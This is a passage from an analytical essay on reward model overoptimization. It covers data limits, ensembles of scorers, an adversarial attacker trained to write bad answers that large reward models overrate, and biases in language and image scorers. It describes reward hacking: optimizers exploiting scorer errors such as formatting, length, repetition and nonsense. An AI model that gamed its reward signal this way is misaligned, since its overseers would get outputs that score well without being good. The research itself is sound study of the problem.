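The second step ignores the KL budget and uses only the data. Since all rewards are independent, the labels contain no information about responses outside the pairs, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The optimized model can at best find the best suitable response in the pairs. The largest of N independent draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, and here N is about 2pM. The 1 inside the logarithm accounts for the possibility that no compared response is worth picking.

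Suppose that p = 0.01 and K = 8, which is almost exactly the KL divergence of best-of-8,192 sampling.

| Comparisons (M) | Compared responses that suit the prompt (2pM) | Limit from the data alone | Limit with K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 | 2.3σ | 2.3σ |
| 6,000 | 120 | 3.1σ | 3.1σ |
| 60,000 | 1,200 | 3.8σ | 3.8σ |
| 300,000 | 6,000 | 4.2σ | 4.0σ |
| 3,000,000 | 60,000 | 4.7σ | 4.0σ |

Using 500 times as many comparisons raises the limit from 2.3σ to 4.0σ. Beyond about 149,000 comparisons, the KL budget is the tighter constraint, so more data helps only if the developer also optimizes harder. Doubling the 2.3σ limit would take about 1.4 million comparisons and a KL budget above 10.

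Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the KL divergence budget, K, grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Under this rule, collecting ten times as many comparisons raises K by only 2.3 nats.

This is more restrictive for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, 2.3 more nats of KL allow ten times as many samples, so the number of samples can grow in proportion to the data. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If that holds, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons in the example would allow only about 1.8 times as many training steps.

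The theorem limits how much a system can gain, but it doesn't predict that the gold reward will fall. In the model, an ideal proxy gives every response its expected reward given the labels, so unfamiliar responses get an average score. Optimizing harder against such a proxy never lowers the expected gold reward, though the gain stops growing when the data run out. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy must score unfamiliar responses too highly, as premise 2 of the argument about learned values requires. A developer can use the law to tell when further optimization stops being useful, but not how bad the results will be after that.

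### How well the law fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They used a 4-billion-parameter language model to generate 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, then grouped each prompt's answers into 300 pairs. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached for any n up to 8,192.

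The formula a + b√log M, where a and b are free constants, fitted the peaks with an R² of 0.992, 0.989 and 0.972 for the three proxy sizes, from smallest to largest. R² measures how much of the variation a formula explains, and 1 is a perfect fit. Weighting all the answers by their scores instead of picking one gave almost the same results. When randomness changed about a third of the labels, R² dropped to between 0.947 and 0.963 for the two smaller proxies. No such test is reported for the largest.

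The experiment clearly rules out formulas linear in M or based on √M, which had R² values of only 0.571 and 0.803 for the smallest proxy. But log M without the square root reached 0.990 for that proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than the proposed law. The square root fitted better for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. The two formulas have nearly the same shape over this range because log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6. It is safer to conclude that each tenfold increase in data brought a similar, modest gain.

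The larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied ones. Collecting 300,000 comparisons on only two prompts would probably produce much less improvement.

### What a good backbone adds

The selection model's law gets the shape of the curve right, but the model can't fully explain the experiment. The test prompts and their answers were new, so almost none of those answers can have appeared in the training comparisons. Under the model, the labels contain no information about such answers, so choosing among them should gain nothing. But best-of-n did raise the gold reward in the experiment, so the proxies must have learned something that applied to answers outside their training data.

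Under the assumption of independent rewards, a scorer can't learn about one image from ratings of others. If people's liking for an image were instead exactly linear in CLIP's features, 769 noise-free ratings of sufficiently varied images would determine all 769 numbers in LAION's head. The predictor would then score every possible image correctly, and no search could exploit it. Real taste is more complicated than that, but more predictable than a separate random number for each image. A better backbone should make a scorer's judgements carry over to more new images. The selection model can represent this only as a larger p, which is inside the logarithm, so multiplying p by ten has exactly the same effect as using ten times the data.

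One *WorldPM* experiment gives direct evidence that preferences carry over from one domain to another. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model only on answers from the mathematics board of StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. It scored 62.9 on a test of ordinary users' preferences between chatbot answers, compared with 62.8 for a model trained on answers from the whole site. Voters on the mathematics board apparently reward many of the same qualities as chatbot users.

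With up to 15 million training pairs, the results depended on the kind of test. On answers with planted factual errors and on polished answers that missed the question, the loss kept falling as a power law in the amount of data, for models of every size from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues suggest that too little training data may cause the weaknesses that optimization exploits. This is encouraging, but other people had written the flawed answers in advance, and a search against a particular reward model can find flaws that no test author thought of.

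More data brought no clear improvement on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues say this is partly because their models became more neutral about style with training, while some of the tests favoured certain styles, such as longer answers. Aesthetic judgement is closer to these subjective tests than to spotting factual errors, so millions more ratings might do little to improve an aesthetic predictor. The choice of data also matters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on almost all the popular public preference datasets combined did no better than one trained on a curated mixture.

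In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a related model. They measure how many bits of information a learned reward contains about what its designer wants, and argue that making the reward safe for a sufficiently capable agent would take impractically many. They conclude that developers must limit the agent's capabilities, and show that the right limit also produces valuable outcomes. Since each comparison provides at most one bit, 300,000 comparisons provide less than 40 kilobytes, not counting the information about people's preferences already in the pretrained backbone.

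### Collecting new comparisons during training

So far the comparisons have all come from before the optimization. Developers can also stop partway, collect comparisons of the model's latest outputs and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement-learning formula. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same in every round, the total gain is

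R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Under the formula, the peak with k rounds is k times as far away and k times as high as with one round. Ten rounds would need roughly ten times as much data and give ten times the gain, far more than the square-root-logarithm law predicts. Gao and colleagues didn't test the formula, and they caution that it must break down when the rounds become too short.

New comparisons would help much less in the selection model. Even if someone chose each pair after seeing all the earlier labels, those labels would give no information about responses that hadn't yet appeared, so the same limit would apply. In practice, training on the first labels makes the generator's next outputs better on average. The next comparisons can also catch outputs that exploit the current reward model, which a fixed dataset can't do.

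In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this with a 9-billion-parameter language model. They updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 prompts, and used estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to decide which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000 comparisons of the original model's answers. They expect that a million comparisons would match ordinary training on a billion, but this extrapolates to five times the largest dataset they used.

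Earlier online methods used fresh comparisons but still got worse after a certain amount of training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that reinforces each answer. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, both supplied the comparisons and judged the results, so any mistakes it made would have gone unnoticed.

No person judged the final outputs in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues either. Gao and colleagues note that optimization can also exploit the difference between the labels and what the labellers want. They mention an earlier project in which a robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. More feedback from people watching from the same angle wouldn't have helped if they kept approving of the fake grasp. Similarly, another 50 million contest votes would give LAION a more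 precise measure of what contest voters reward.

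## Whether ensembles of scorers prevent exploitation

A developer can train several scorers and combine their scores instead of building one better scorer. If the scorers make different mistakes, an image that gets an undeserved high score from one probably won't get one from the rest. The more mistakes the scorers share, the less well this works.

### Ways to combine scores

The usual choices are the mean of the scores, their minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose an image deserves a 5, and five scorers give it 5, 5, 5, 5 and 9. The mean is 5.8, so a generator still gains something by fooling one scorer. The minimum is 5, which removes the gain. A penalized score is

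mean − λ · variance,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The variance here is 2.56, so with λ = 0.5 the image gets 4.52 and loses to an ordinary image that all five scorers rate 5.

Now suppose all five scorers wrongly give the image a 9. The mean and the minimum are both 9 and the variance is zero, so all three rules give the image a 9.

Taking the minimum across scorers also requires their scores to share a scale. Scores from reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, so the lowest score may come from a scorer that gives low scores to every answer to that prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Aesthetic predictors learn from ratings on a fixed scale, so they don't have this problem.

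### Shared and private errors

A simple model shows when averaging helps. Each scorer's error has a part that all the scorers share, with variance s, and an independent private part, with variance v. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the results for k scorers:

variance of the mean's error = s + v/k

expected disagreement = v(k − 1)/k

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the individual scores and their mean.

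If s and v are both 0.5, a single scorer has an error variance of 1. Four scorers reduce it to 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, twenty reduce it to 0.525, and no number of scorers reduces it below 0.5. With this much shared error, four scorers are equivalent to only 1.6 fully independent ones, and an unlimited number are equivalent to two. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same levelling-off for the accuracy of combined models.

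The expected disagreement among the four is 0.375 whatever the value of s. If all four scorers give an image a 9, the image may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 5 and all four overrate it by 4 points. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that adding any amount to an output's true quality and subtracting it from every scorer's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error therefore requires information from outside the ensemble or a further assumption about the errors.

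They also calculate how much a search can exploit. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the best-scoring of K candidates is overrated on average by at most

√(2 · variance · log K).

For 1,000 candidates, this limit is 3.7 with the single scorer above, 2.9 with four scorers and 2.6 with infinitely many. With four scorers, a developer could draw about 63,000 candidates before the limit rose back to 3.7, and with infinitely many, a million. This helps substantially in best-of-n sampling, where every candidate costs money, but it is less reassuring for gradient methods such as DRaFT, which search much harder.

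Taking the minimum of the four scores isn't always safer than taking their mean. When errors are normally distributed, the minimum has an error variance of about 0.75, compared with 0.625 for the mean. The minimum is better suited to rare, large private errors, like the lone 9 in the earlier example.

### Two studies with language models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment by Gao and colleagues with openly available models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard, and most of the proxies had 44 million parameters. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned five proxies from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons. Only the random seed differed, which set the starting weights of the scalar head and the order of the data. In one version, they mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate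 disagreement between human raters.

The best-of-n sampling experiments used up to 12,500 answers. They showed no overoptimization when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or penalizing variance, but taking the mean did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold reward was higher than the single-scorer average by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

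Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. A single scorer needed a KL penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five scorers disagreed during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance between their scores rose about 2.5-fold when the language model was trained to maximize the mean score, but by only about 20% when training also penalized variance. The model trained on the mean alone had evidently been finding answers that some scorers overrated and others didn't. An ensemble can catch this kind of error, and small scorers trained on noisy labels probably make a lot of them.

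Eisenstein and colleagues tested what happens when the scorers in an ensemble don't all start from the same pretrained model. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text each copy saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, so they could compare ensembles of five scorers with different pretraining seeds to ensembles of five with the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning seeds.

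The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts. A scorer, or an ensemble that averaged its members' scores, chose the best of 64 summaries. A larger T5 reward model then compared the chosen summary with one from the unoptimized language model. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that the chosen summary won.

| Size of each scorer | One scorer | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
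|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |

Varying the pretraining seed more than doubled the benefit of the ensemble at every size. Five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter scorers did about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter scorer, with a similar total number of parameters. The rule for combining scores mattered much less. At 3 billion parameters, taking the minimum score from the separately pretrained scorers gave a win rate of 88.3%, slightly lower than taking the mean.

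Another measurement shows how much scorers' errors overlap when they share the same pretraining. When a 3-billion-parameter scorer chose the best of 64 summaries, its own score for the winner was 2.21 points above the average summary. The advantage was 1.96 points when measured by scorers with a different fine-tuning seed, and 1.68 points when measured by scorers with a different pretraining seed. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore revealed less than half as much overestimation as changing the pretraining seed. Neither comparison can reveal errors that all 25 scorers of that size share.

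In reinforcement learning, policies trained against ensembles of separately pretrained scorers were the least likely to overoptimize, but the advantage of these ensembles varied. With 770-million-parameter scorers and the weakest KL penalty, the gold reward for summaries was 1.43 for a single scorer, 1.56 for five scorers with different fine-tuning seeds and 2.04 for five with different pretraining seeds. With 3-billion-parameter scorers, the figures were 1.73, 2.36 and 2.37, so nearly all of the gain came from using five scorers instead of one.

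Some exploits worked on every member of an ensemble. A chatbot trained for helpfulness put about half of its answers in list form, although only about 8% of answers in the training comparisons were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the language model was trained for quality, and became short and vague when it was trained for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles extrapolate. Members disagree about borderline cases similar to their training data, but they can all make the same mistake on cases far from it.

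### Several aesthetic heads on one CLIP

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested an ensemble of aesthetic predictors in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*. Their method, BRAID, trains several heads on resampled copies of the data and uses their lowest score as the reward. It also penalizes KL divergence from the original generator. For images, they trained four heads on CLIP embeddings and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on animal prompts. A second version uses one head and subtracts a penalty that is larger for images unlike the training data.

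The training images were 255,490 photographs from AVA, but Uehara and colleagues replaced the contest scores with scores from LAION's version 2 predictor, which let them use that predictor as the gold standard. It was a poor standard because it gave high scores to nearly identical images that ignored the prompt. They therefore had LLaVA, a vision-language model, check whether each image contained the requested animal, and set the score to zero if it didn't.

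Training without an uncertainty penalty failed suddenly. The original generator's corrected score averaged 5.79, and four checkpoints from this training averaged 6.23, 6.87, 6.48 and 0.20. All 400 test images from each of the first two checkpoints showed the right animal, but 50 from the third and 389 from the fourth did not. The third checkpoint's 350 valid images averaged about 7.4, so the aesthetic score was still rising on images that showed the right animal.

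Both versions of BRAID beat ordinary training on the corrected score, though Uehara and colleagues show the gain only in a chart, without a number. Both methods used the same KL penalty, so the improvement must come from the uncertainty penalty. The heads couldn't have detected a missing animal, since they don't receive the prompt. Taking the minimum of their scores probably helped indirectly, by lowering the reward for extreme images.

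This is weak evidence that an ensemble can fix an aesthetic predictor's errors, because the gold standard, LAION's predictor, was itself an aesthetic predictor that uses CLIP embeddings. If CLIP gives an ugly texture an embedding similar to that of a beautiful photograph, LAION's predictor overrates the texture, the four heads learn to overrate it too, and the evaluation counts the texture as a success.

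Uehara and colleagues gave their heads fewer and narrower layers than LAION's to make LAION's predictor hard to copy. Their heads are still more flexible, because they have working ReLUs and LAION's published head is equivalent to a single linear layer. A plain linear head trained on 255,490 noise-free LAION scores should have recovered the predictor almost exactly, leaving very little to exploit. The errors that BRAID guarded against therefore came largely from the choice of heads.

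An ensemble of LAION's own linear heads would have even less to offer. The mean of k linear heads is

(1/k) Σᵢ (wᵢ·e + bᵢ) = w̄·e + b̄,

where w̄ and b̄ are the averages of the weights and constants. Averaging a hundred such heads on one CLIP model produces another linear head with a single direction. With as many ratings as LAION had, the heads would also be nearly identical on ordinary photographs. Taking the minimum does produce something new, since an image then has to score well along every head's direction. But two images with the same embedding still get the same score from every head, however different they look.

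In the arithmetic above, s includes all of the frozen backbone's errors. If an ensemble of aesthetic heads on one CLIP model failed to stop exploitation, that would therefore be weak evidence that separately pretrained scorers would fail too. Clark and colleagues' mixture of three scorers comes closer to testing different backbones, but two of the three start from the same CLIP model.

Developers of text reward models also put several small heads on one shared backbone. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. Evidence is mixed on how much sharing a backbone weakens an ensemble. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a reward model with three linear heads did about as well in reinforcement learning as three complete reward models.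 But all of them used a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, so the comparison doesn't show what separately pretrained scorers would have added. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a study in which ensembles built with LoRA, which changes how the backbone processes its input, were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads.

### How independent large scorers are

Even the separately pretrained scorers in *Helping or Herding?* had the same architecture, drew their pretraining text from the same web collection, C4, and learned each task from the same labels. Models from different companies should differ more.

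*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on school mathematics problems. The judges were the model itself and one frozen model from each of the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Each judge was asked whether a solution was correct, and the reward was the average log-probability of "Yes". Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted even when the answer was wrong.

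Averaging log-probabilities penalizes dissent heavily, so a lenient rule for combining the scores doesn't explain this failure. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 0.1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it about 18%. The experiment is a limited guide to reward models, because the judges were general language models responding to an instruction, with no training on human preferences, and one of them was the model being optimized.

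Showing the judges the correct answer for 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse. Outside information like this is needed when the judges share errors. Aesthetic and moral questions have no answer key, so the nearest equivalent would be to have people carefully judge a small share of the outputs during training.

Afrin and Shihab tried to measure independence directly. In one test, a panel of four judges had about the same error variance as 1.5 independent judges. If the judges are equally accurate, their errors have an average correlation of about 0.56, and a panel of such judges, however large, could never be worth more than about 1.8 independent ones. They also cite Guneet Kohli's 2026 paper *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

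The figure of 1.5 may be too low. Afrin and Shihab didn't know the true quality of the answers, so they measured errors against the scores of another learned judge. If that judge underrates an answer, the four others all seem to overrate it, which looks like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures of quality can solve this problem if the measures' errors are independent. But their test on mathematics problems used 80 pairs of answers, and they estimate that a precise result would take about 100,000.

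The same problems have answers that can be checked, so they give a cleaner measure of whether an ensemble helps. With 32 attempts at each problem, selecting by the mean score of five judges gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than selecting by a single judge's score did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate rules for combining scores clearly beat the plain mean. Only 3% of the attempts were correct, so the judges had few correct answers to find.

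These experiments used fairly small models, and nobody has shown how the correlation changes among the largest reward models. More varied pretraining should reduce errors that come from the backbone, but it can't remove errors in the labels if every scorer learns from the same labels. Five image networks pretrained on separate collections and then fine-tuned on AVA would all learn the taste of the same contest voters, so their agreement could reflect that shared taste and still look like confidence.

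## Errors that remain in large reward models

Researchers can also test the argument from aesthetic predictors by looking for the same kinds of mistakes in the largest reward models they can examine. If those models make them too, small scorers are a fair guide to what goes wrong in large models, though not to how soon it goes wrong.

It helps to split a scorer's error in two. The total error e(x) is the score s(x) minus the true value v(x). Let h(x) be the average score that the people who supplied the labels would give x if they saw it. Then

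e(x) = [s(x) − h(x)] + [h(x) − v(x)].

The first bracket is the generalization error, which occurs when the scorer fails to predict its own raters' judgement of an unfamiliar input. The second is the label error, which occurs when that judgement was itself narrow or mistaken. Suppose an image deserves a 2 and the scorer gives it a 9. If the raters would have given it a 2, all 7 points are generalization error, and a larger scorer or more ratings might remove them. If the raters would have given it an 8, 6 of the 7 points are label error, and a scorer that matched the raters perfectly would still overrate the image.

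A larger scorer can have a larger total error if it learns a prejudice that a smaller one did not. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems. Scorers fail on outputs that were rare in their training data, and a single number leaves out much of what people care about in a particular context.

### Searching for answers that large models overrate

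The largest scorer in the RewardDance experiments had 26 billion parameters. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attacked language reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write bad answers that the target would score highly. The attacker's reward for an answer was

R₁ − λR₂, provided that R₁ > T.

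R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is a second reward model's score, and T is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so once an answer had passed the threshold, the attacker gained most by pushing R₂ as low as possible.

An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacker's answer above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged 50 samples for each method, and two large language models judged answers to 128 prompts. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model against each target in the usual way, but for three times as long as it took to get the best results. The table shows success rates in percent.

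| | Skywork, 27B | Llama-Nemotron, 70B | Nemotron, 340B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker, human judges | 100 | 83 | 79 |
| Trained attacker, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | 99 | 71 | 76 |
| Trained attacker, judged by Llama 405B | 99 | 24 | 82 |
| Ordinary training for too long, human judges | 20 | 24 | 18 |

Even the 340B model therefore has large generalization errors. The attacker that found them started out as a model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the scorer. The success rate is lower for the two bigger targets, but size may not be the reason, because the targets also differ in their base models and training data. The gap between 83% and 79% is also smaller than the standard error of either figure. The one low result, 24%, comes from a Llama model judging attacks on a reward model also built on Llama, and the two may share some errors. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial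 answers can fool the judging models too.

Ordinary training exposed far fewer of these errors. Only about a fifth of its answers counted as successful attacks, and Bukharin and colleagues say that overoptimized answers were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. In a separate test with an 8B target and a 70B gold model, they applied a stricter standard, requiring a gold score about two standard deviations below average. The trained attacker met this standard for every test prompt, and ordinary training met it for 1.3% of them.

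The three large reward models that Bukharin and colleagues attacked each had a different weakness. One overrated answers that repeated the prompt, another accepted nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the third gave high scores to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others, so averaging the scores of several models could reduce such errors. Averaging can't remove errors that the models share, however. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker couldn't find shared errors, because it got a high reward only when a second model disagreed with the target.

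### What retraining changed

Bukharin and colleagues then tried to repair reward models with 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer as the preferred one and a successful attack as the rejected one, and trained a new reward model from scratch. The attacks were so reliably bad that people didn't need to label the pairs. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked.

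Language models also stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps when trained against the repaired reward models. Their peak quality improved only slightly, and the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

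This is strong evidence that developers can fix particular generalization errors with little data once they have found them, but weaker evidence that few errors were left, because the only test was a new attack of the same kind. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that scorers and the models trained against them can develop shared blind spots, which such an attack would miss. Bukharin and colleagues also never retrained the 70B or 340B model.

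A similar repair would be easy to try on LAION's predictor. Someone could add the abstract textures that high-scoring generators produce to the training data, give them low ratings, and refit the head. A linear head could learn the correction only if CLIP's features separate those textures from good photographs, so the result would also help show how much of the error comes from the backbone.

### The highest-scoring words

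In the argument about human values, a bad outcome has to beat the best one, whereas the attacker only had to beat an ordinary answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters score every possible one-token answer. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and there were about 128,000 of them for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Because every token was scored, no optimizer could find a one-token answer that scored higher than the top one in their results.

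The highest-scoring one-word answers are mostly sensible. A 2B model built on Gemma ranked variants of "love" near the top, with "wonder" and "hope" close behind. A 3B model from the same developer, built on Llama, ranked "freedom" first. The one-word answer that a learned scorer rates highest can therefore look quite human, which is the sort of evidence Soares asked for in the debate about faces.

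Longer answers give a search more possibilities to try. Christian and colleagues ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient on the 2B model. This method uses the scorer's gradient to propose token swaps and keeps those that raise the score. For the same question, "LOVE" with the asterisks that mark bold text scored 9.05, compared with 4.56 for "LOVE" alone. When they dropped the request for a single word and allowed about twenty tokens, the search produced effusive, ungrammatical text about love and imperfection. The scorer had evidently learned to reward enthusiasm and formatting, with little weight on whether the answer was a sentence. They didn't report this search for the larger models, so it doesn't show whether a larger scorer would have avoided these errors.

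The ten models were also compared with rankings from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the users. Ignoring ties, these averages correspond to agreement on about 78% and 65% of pairs.

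The users aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models weren't given, so some disagreement is expected. The models' top-ranked items are better evidence of error. Out of more than 7,000 items, five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one 8B model ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. It's hard to believe that the people who labelled the training data would have put the sports bra first. Both 8B models nevertheless rank among the top twenty on RewardBench.

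None of the top-ranked tokens that Christian and colleagues list for the 27B models are odd in this way. But every 27B model in the sample was built on Gemma and every 8B model on Llama, so the effects of size and base model can't be separated. When Christian and colleagues tried to predict how similarly two models would rank tokens, parameter count added almost nothing after accounting for RewardBench rank.

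The models also made serious errors in the other direction, marking down ordinary names for minority groups. "Black people" was about 200th in the users' ranking and averaged about 6,600th in the models'. Christian and colleagues suggest that such terms appear disproportionately in answers that raters rejected as harmful. If that is right, the models learned to penalize mentions of a group because raters had rejected hateful answers that mentioned it. That would be a generalization error, even though a pattern in the labels caused it.

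### Leanings from pretraining

The split between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) counted words about relationships and words about individual achievement among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Reward models built on Gemma had on average 5 relationship words and no achievement words, while those built on Llama had 3.7 and 2.3. The difference also appeared when both kinds were trained on identical preference data. They traced it to the original language models, before any training on human preferences.

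Neither answer is obviously an error. The labels didn't determine the answer, so the base model did, as Yudkowsky's counting argument would suggest.

Larger base models didn't converge on one answer. The 2026 study compared Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion, using for each word the score

½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where p is the probability of the word under the Gemma model and q its probability under the Llama model. "Freedom" scored above "love" in all 21 comparisons, and the gap generally grew with size. Part of that growth may only reflect confidence, since the score gives more weight to words that either model is likely to produce, and a larger model may put more of its probability on one favourite answer. The trend also concerns language models, and nobody has shown the same growth in the reward models built on them.

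### Length and confidence

Some errors in language reward models come partly from the labels and partly from how the model generalizes. The best known is a preference for long answers. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites counts from open preference datasets showing that people chose the longer of two answers 56 to 63% of the time. Longer answers often contain more information, so this preference isn't necessarily a mistake unless a reward model extrapolates it too far.

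Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including one that ranked first on the current version of RewardBench. They compared wrong and correct answers to school mathematics problems, first in a version of about 170 words and then in one padded to about 480. An older model performed at chance with the short answers but often picked the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models gave correct answers lower scores when they were padded, sometimes lower than wrong ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

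All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated without hedging than when it began with an admission of doubt. Adding such an admission to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.

A simple repair worked for errors involving length and expressions of doubt. For length, Fein and colleagues subtracted the average internal activation for short answers from the average for padded ones, and removed the resulting direction before the head computed the score. *BiasReducer* (2026) reports a related method that edits only the linear head, and it improved five reward models by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three benchmarks. The backbone must already have represented quality separately enough from length for a better readout to tell them apart, so its size wasn't the main obstacle for these errors.

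The same treatment did not fix sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues think that such errors depend on context and are hard to separate from real signs of quality. They tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether the problem fades in much larger ones.

### Scorers that mark down requested ugliness

*Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, has the clearest material on label errors in image scorers, much of it about HPSv3, the successor to HPSv2. HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while typical polished AI images score about 10 to 15. Images that Google's generator Nano Banana made from ordinary captions averaged 12.1 with a standard deviation of 2.98, so *The Scream*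 scored 2.3 standard deviations below their mean. The paper's conference poster lists a score of 1.73 for Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*.

Famous paintings are an imperfect test of HPSv3, which was trained mainly on AI images and photographs. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that consistently low scores, whatever their cause, make generators less likely to produce such styles.

Their second experiment avoids the problem by using only generated images. They took 300 captions of everyday scenes and had a language model rewrite them to include things people usually dislike, such as blur, gloom or clashing colours. A generator made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. Each scorer received the rewritten caption and both images. A large vision-language model was used to determine which image fitted the rewritten caption better, and its choices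 agreed well with those of human judges.

| Scorer | Trained on human preferences | Agreement with the judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | no | 96.5 |
| CLIP | no | 91.3 |
| PickScore | yes | 85.1 |
| HPS | yes | 83.5 |
| ImageReward | yes | 76.2 |
| MPS | yes | 70.6 |
| HPSv2.1 | yes | 56.5 |
| HPSv3 | yes | 38.1 |

CLIP and BLIP, which only measure how well an image matches a text, did best. Several of the other scorers started from one of these two networks, so training on human preferences had made them worse at this task. HPSv3, the most recent of the three HPS scorers, did worse than guessing. The effect was larger for faces. When the prompt asked for an angry face, HPSv3 scored a happy one higher 81% of the time, while BLIP was right 96% of the time.

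This fits the idea that a better scorer can copy a narrow preference more faithfully, but doesn't prove it, because the HPS scorers differ in training data as well as backbone.

Guo and colleagues write that the scorers' behaviour "should not be interpreted as a technical failure", since it reflects the goal of matching what most people like. That is a reasonable reading of the low score for *The Scream*. If the average rater prefers a glossy landscape, the score is an accurate prediction, and the mistake is treating the average rater's liking as the measure of a good image.

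The remark fits the angry faces less well. A rater who saw a request for an angry face would presumably not choose a smiling one. If the raters mostly saw prompts for pleasant things, an attractive image usually matched the prompt too, so their choices gave little information about which should matter more when the two conflict. HPSv3 then favoured attractiveness. By the definition above, that is a generalization error, and a few thousand comparisons with unpleasant prompts might correct it. Having the original raters judge the image pairs would show how much of each error is involved.

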